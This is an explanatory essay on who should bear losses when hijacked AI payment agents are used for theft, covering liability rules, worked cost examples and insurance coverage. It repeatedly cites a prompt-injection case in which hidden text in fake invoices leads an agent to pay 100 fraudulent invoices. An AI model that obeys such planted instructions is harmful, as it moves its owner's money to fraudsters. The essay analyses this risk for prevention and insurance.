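| Operator of a system that an agent broke into | Owner or developer | Intentional access, or carelessness that caused a recoverable loss | Often nobody intended the break-in |
| Third party with a financial loss | Developer | The developer was careless | Courts rarely compensate purely financial loss in negligence |
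| Individual using the new EU directive | Developer | A defect caused injury or covered damage | Stolen money and work data don't count |
| Owner who has compensated a third party | Developer | The developer broke the contract or was careless | The contract may cap the claim at a small sum |

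## Where should the loss fall, and will insurers carry it?

Under current refund and liability rules, who pays depends mostly on who consented and who was careless. Economists instead start by asking which rule would lead to the lowest total cost, counting both the stolen money and what people spend to prevent theft.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this approach in 1970. Preventing every accident would be wasteful, because some precautions cost more than the accidents they prevent. The law should put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, so that this party has a reason to take precautions. The law should spread the remaining losses widely, because a thousand people can each lose £1 more easily than one person can lose £1,000.

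American courts have a similar test for carelessness, called the Hand formula. It comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner was careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P × L should include only the expected loss it prevents.

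### A worked example with 100,000 owners

Suppose 100,000 owners use the same agent, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of losing £800 to a hijacker. On average, 200 of them lose a total of £160,000 a year. The developer could make a fix that costs £60,000 a year and prevents 75% of the thefts. Each owner could carry out checks that cost £3 a year and prevent 90%. The bank could add a control that costs £50,000 a year and prevents 50%.

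The table assumes that each precaution stops the same share of whatever thefts the others miss.

| Who takes the precaution | Cost of precautions | Remaining theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £160,000 | £160,000 |
| Developer | £60,000 | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| Bank | £50,000 | £80,000 | £130,000 |
| Owners | £300,000 | £16,000 | £316,000 |
| Developer and bank | £110,000 | £20,000 | £130,000 |
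| Developer and owners | £360,000 | £4,000 | £364,000 |
| Bank and owners | £350,000 | £8,000 | £358,000 |
| All three | £410,000 | £2,000 | £412,000 |

The developer's fix alone gives the lowest total. The owners' checks prevent the most theft, but each owner would spend £3 to avoid an expected loss of £1.44.

Without the developer's fix, the bank's control would cost £50,000 and save £80,000. With the fix, only £40,000 of theft remains, so the control would cost more than it could save. A court that applied the Hand formula to the bank alone could therefore find the bank careless for omitting a control that isn't worth its cost once the developer has made the fix.

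If the bank's control prevented 90% of thefts, the total cost with that control alone would be £66,000, and the bank should pay instead. A 90% rate may be more realistic for agents that pay invoices, where a list of approved payees works well, than for shopping agents. The least-cost avoider may therefore depend on the agent's job.

If each theft were £8,000 instead of £800, it would be best for both the developer and the bank to act, at a total cost of £310,000. If only one of them acted, the total cost would be at least £460,000.

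### How each rule would work in the example

A liability rule is useful here if it gives the developer a reason to make the fix. The next table shows what each party would do if it cared only about its own costs and couldn't bargain with the others.

| Who bears the loss | What happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Nobody acts | £160,000 |
| Developer | The developer makes the fix | £100,000 |
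| Bank | The bank adds its control | £130,000 |
| All three, in equal shares | Nobody acts | £160,000 |

Leaving the loss with owners, as several American banks' new terms try to do, gives one of the two worst results here. The owners would be better off if each paid the developer 60p for the fix, which would save each of them £1.20. But 100,000 strangers can't easily negotiate together, and an owner usually can't tell whether a developer that charges 60p more has made its agent safer.

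Bank reimbursement does better, and might do better still if the bank could bargain with the developer. A bank that would otherwise refund £160,000 has good reason to refuse the agent access until the developer makes the fix. Banks can make that demand more easily than owners can, but if the owners used many banks, each bank would gain only part of the benefit.

Sharing the loss equally can leave everyone with too little reason to prevent it. The developer would pay £60,000 for a fix that avoids £120,000 of losses, but would save only its third, £40,000. The bank would spend £50,000 on its control and save about £27,000. The UK's refund scheme for deceived payers has a milder version of this problem, because the sending and receiving banks each pay half. If the sending bank had to pay for the whole £50,000 control, it would save only £40,000 in refunds.

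Developer liability gives the lowest cost whether it is strict or applies only to carelessness (negligence), but the choice between them determines who bears the remaining £40,000 in losses. Under strict liability, the developer pays for these losses and can spread the cost by charging every owner 40p. Under negligence, a developer that has made the fix owes nothing, so about 50 owners lose £800 each.

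A negligence claim also requires somebody to find out what the developer did. If that costs several hundred pounds per claim, it isn't worth doing for an £800 theft. The bank could instead refund each owner immediately, then recover the money for thousands of refunds from the developer in a single case.

### Developers that can't pay

The same average loss could come as a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that one flaw hits all 100,000 owners, who lose £80 million between them. The expected loss is still £160,000, and a £60,000 fix that cuts the chance by 75% is still worth making. But a developer with only £5 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is just £10,000. The developer wouldn't pay £60,000 for a fix that saves it £7,500.

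Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses defendants like this, who can't pay the full damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 judgment the same as the risk of a $30,000 one. The problem is less severe under negligence, because taking proper care removes the liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes a claim less likely. In the disaster example, a developer would need assets of about £40 million before the fix was worth its cost under strict liability, but only about £30 million under negligence.

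Such a developer also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 judgment, 70% of the premium would cover losses they could not have paid themselves.

The government could make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell found that this leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and set the premium to match. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make developers less careful, because a fully insured developer no longer risks even its own £5 million.

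A minimum level of assets would keep out developers that can't pay, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it can also exclude some that should be allowed to operate. A small developer might be able to cover its expected losses of £160,000 a year but never hold £80 million in assets. The law could instead extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the developer, such as the supplier of its model. That would help only if the supplier could make the agent safer.

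### Money posted in advance

Another proposal, described in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), is to make a business that runs an agent deposit collateral before a job. An evaluator checks the result, and the business gets the collateral back if the job succeeds. It may forfeit some of the collateral after an unauthorised transfer, which gives the victim money to claim even if the business has gone bankrupt.

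The deposit is expensive if it has to cover a disaster. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up £80 million costs £4 million a year, 25 times the expected loss. A deposit makes more sense for a single risky payment, such as the first one to a new supplier, when the operator can get the deposit back within days. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the owner had authorised the payment, the same question that makes bank refunds uncertain.

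Some proposals would have agents risk something other than money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing time or have their public audit record marked down, but leaves the details to later work. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, would let agents stake their reputations. A staked reputation gives the victim of a £900 theft nothing to collect. Xu's design also lets an agent create a new identity at any time, so the operator of an agent that has lost its reputation could start again, though with no reputation to stake.

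### Moral hazard and slower adoption

People may take less care when someone else pays for the loss, which economists call moral hazard. An owner with a guaranteed refund might stop checking payments or choose the cheapest agent. In the worked example, checking payments costs more than it saves, so it wouldn't matter if owners stopped. The harm would come from neglecting a precaution that costs almost nothing, such as keeping an agent's wallet separate from the inbox that receives its security codes.

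Refund schemes often try to prevent this by making the owner pay the first part of a loss. But if the owner pays the first £100 and the chance of a theft is 0.2% a year, the expected cost is only 20p a year. An owner whose recklessness raised the chance to 5% would still expect to pay only £5. Refusing refunds to grossly negligent owners would raise the reckless owner's expected cost to £40 without penalising careful owners, though the bank and the owner may argue about what counts as gross negligence.

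Developers can be careless at other people's expense too. If banks refund every theft and can't recover the money, a developer saves £60,000 by leaving out the fix.

Liability could also slow adoption by making agents more expensive. A strictly liable developer in the example would have to charge each owner £1 a year, with 60p covering the fix and 40p the remaining thefts. That shouldn't put many people off, since without the fix each owner faces an expected loss of £1.60. But a real developer can't predict its losses this precisely, so it might add a large margin or remove the payment feature. People who would have paid £1 would then lose a useful service.

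Firms may also hold back from using AI when nobody knows who will pay for losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors. The paper also gives an estimate that a poor insurance market could cost the US some $200 billion in output over ten years. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The company also produced it by rescaling an International Monetary Fund forecast without access to the full model.

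### What happened when card companies moved the loss

Card networks have used liability before to speed up the adoption of safer technology. Until October 2015, when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss. The networks then moved that loss to whichever side had the weaker technology. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the magnetic stripe, the shop's side paid. If both had upgraded, the bank still paid.

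Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 76% between September 2015 and December 2018. The chips reduced the fraud, but the rule gave shops a reason to buy the terminals. The networks gave petrol stations until 2021 because pumps were expensive to replace, which makes sense under the Hand formula. Thieves turned to online purchases, where a chip in the card doesn't help.

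A similar rule for agents could make the bank pay if the developer supports a check on new payees and the bank doesn't, and make the developer pay if only the bank supports it. The rule would need a safeguard that is easy to verify and that stops the fraud. A shop's chip reader is easy to see, but inspecting an agent doesn't show whether it will obey the next hidden instruction. Signed mandates are easy to verify, but rewarding companies just for using them wouldn't have prevented the £900 loss.

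### Which insurance policy would pay for fake invoices?

Suppose a larger firm's agent pays 100 fake invoices of £900 before anyone notices, and the bank refuses to refund the £90,000. The firm may have several insurance policies, but each insurer would have an argument for refusing to pay.

Most cyber insurance policies are designed for losses from a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The fraudster never logged in to the firm's systems, and the agent used access that the firm had given it, so the insurer could deny that an intrusion occurred. The firm could reply that planting hidden instructions is a way of breaking in. Its position is stronger than that of PocketOS, where no attacker was involved.

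Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, reports that some cyber insurers have added wording that treats a security failure caused by AI like any other and covers transfers that result from deepfake instructions. The deepfake clause may not help with the invoices, because they used ordinary text to deceive an AI system, whereas a deepfake uses AI to deceive a person. The policy may also have a much lower limit for AI claims. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for them.

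Crime insurance fits the loss better because it covers theft and fraud. These policies often cover "computer fraud" and may separately cover "social engineering", in which a fraudster tricks an employee into paying. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud includes fake bank details sent by email. In *Apache v Great American* (2016), the Fifth Circuit ruled that it did not, because the email was only incidental to a payment that employees made. In *American Tooling Center v Travelers* (2018), the Sixth Circuit made the insurer cover about $834,000 that a manufacturer had sent to someone posing as its supplier.

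An agent could strengthen the firm's claim for computer fraud, because no employee came between the email and the payment. For the same reason, it could weaken a claim under social engineering cover if the policy requires that the fraudster deceived an employee. The insurer might also cite an exclusion for payments by someone the firm had authorised to use its systems, and the parties would then have to argue about whether "someone" includes software.

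Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims that the firm did its work badly. It wouldn't normally replace the firm's own £90,000, but it might pay if the firm were an accountant whose agent had paid the invoices with a client's money. Li also matches this kind of policy to a hypothetical case in which an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. However, according to Salangsang, some insurers want to exclude claims that result from the use of AI in any form.

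The insurer and the firm could also argue about whether the thefts were one loss or 100. If the firm has to pay the first £10,000 of each loss, the insurer would pay £80,000 if the thefts count as one loss and nothing if they count as 100. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should specify when several errors count as one loss.

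### Exclusions and new policies

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. The owner pays nothing extra for this cover, but may find out only after a loss whether the insurer agrees that the policy applies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), one of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any machine-learning model that can create content or responses. That definition would include almost every agent built on a language model.

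The exclusion makes little difference to the fake invoices, because general liability insurance covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, not stolen money. It matters more if an agent defames somebody. Several large insurers have also filed exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. An approved form removes cover only once it is in a customer's policy, so owners have reason to read the changes at each renewal.

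Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording rather than excluded AI. But some are discussing exclusions for losses caused when an agent makes an expensive decision while working as designed. An owner could then be covered if a criminal hijacked the agent to make a payment, but not if the agent made the same payment by mistake.

New policies explicitly cover AI failures such as false output and data leaks, with limits of up to $50 million, although Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. Before selling one, an insurer may want to know whether the agent can act or only recommend, who supervises it and how it performed in simulated attacks. An insurer could refuse a claim if the firm had let a required safety certificate lapse.

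Insurers may ask whether a firm follows the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of Willison's three ingredients for a data leak. The power to make important changes counts as a way to send information out. The agent in this example would break the rule because it reads suppliers' emails, looks up the firm's accounts and sends payments, which gives it all three.

Insurers that monitor agents could reduce the moral hazard that worried Shavell. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to watch every agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It has raised $10 million, so it would presumably need larger insurers behind it to cover many big losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the cost of cover from how an agent behaves.

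Such pricing will be difficult because agents leave sparse audit trails and can respond differently to the same situation, as Li points out. An insurer would probably require a log that the agent can't edit.

### Thousands of claims at once

Insurance works well when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of losing £90,000 through its agent. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, or £1.8 million, which comes to £180 per firm. A year with more than 40 claims would occur less than once in 10,000 years, so £3.6 million would almost always cover a year's claims.

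Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and there is a 0.2% chance each year that one flaw hits them all. The average loss is still £1.8 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and £900 million about once in 500 years. If it kept £900 million ready at a cost of 5% a year, it would have to charge each firm about £4,500 a year on top of the £180.

Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, but each offers several models, and many products can switch to another supplier if one fails. Switching helps more with a breakdown than with a theft, because a theft can go unnoticed, and nobody switches until they notice a problem.

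Salangsang reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI company's error. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses that start with the model company, since no individual customer can control them.

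That exclusion could bar the claim for the fake invoices. The insurer could argue that the model caused the loss by obeying the hidden text. The firm could reply that the cause was its own failure to check the payees, which the policy might cover, but it would then be in the odd position of having to prove its own carelessness to get paid. Without detailed logs, the two would find it hard to settle the dispute.

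Insurers could cover more of this risk by passing some of it to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and can balance it against unrelated risks such as hurricanes. Trout and colleagues also suggest a shared fund for AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support for the very largest losses. They think private insurers could withstand a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. A £900 million theft is far below that, so it wouldn't need government support if insurers had spread the risk widely enough beforehand.
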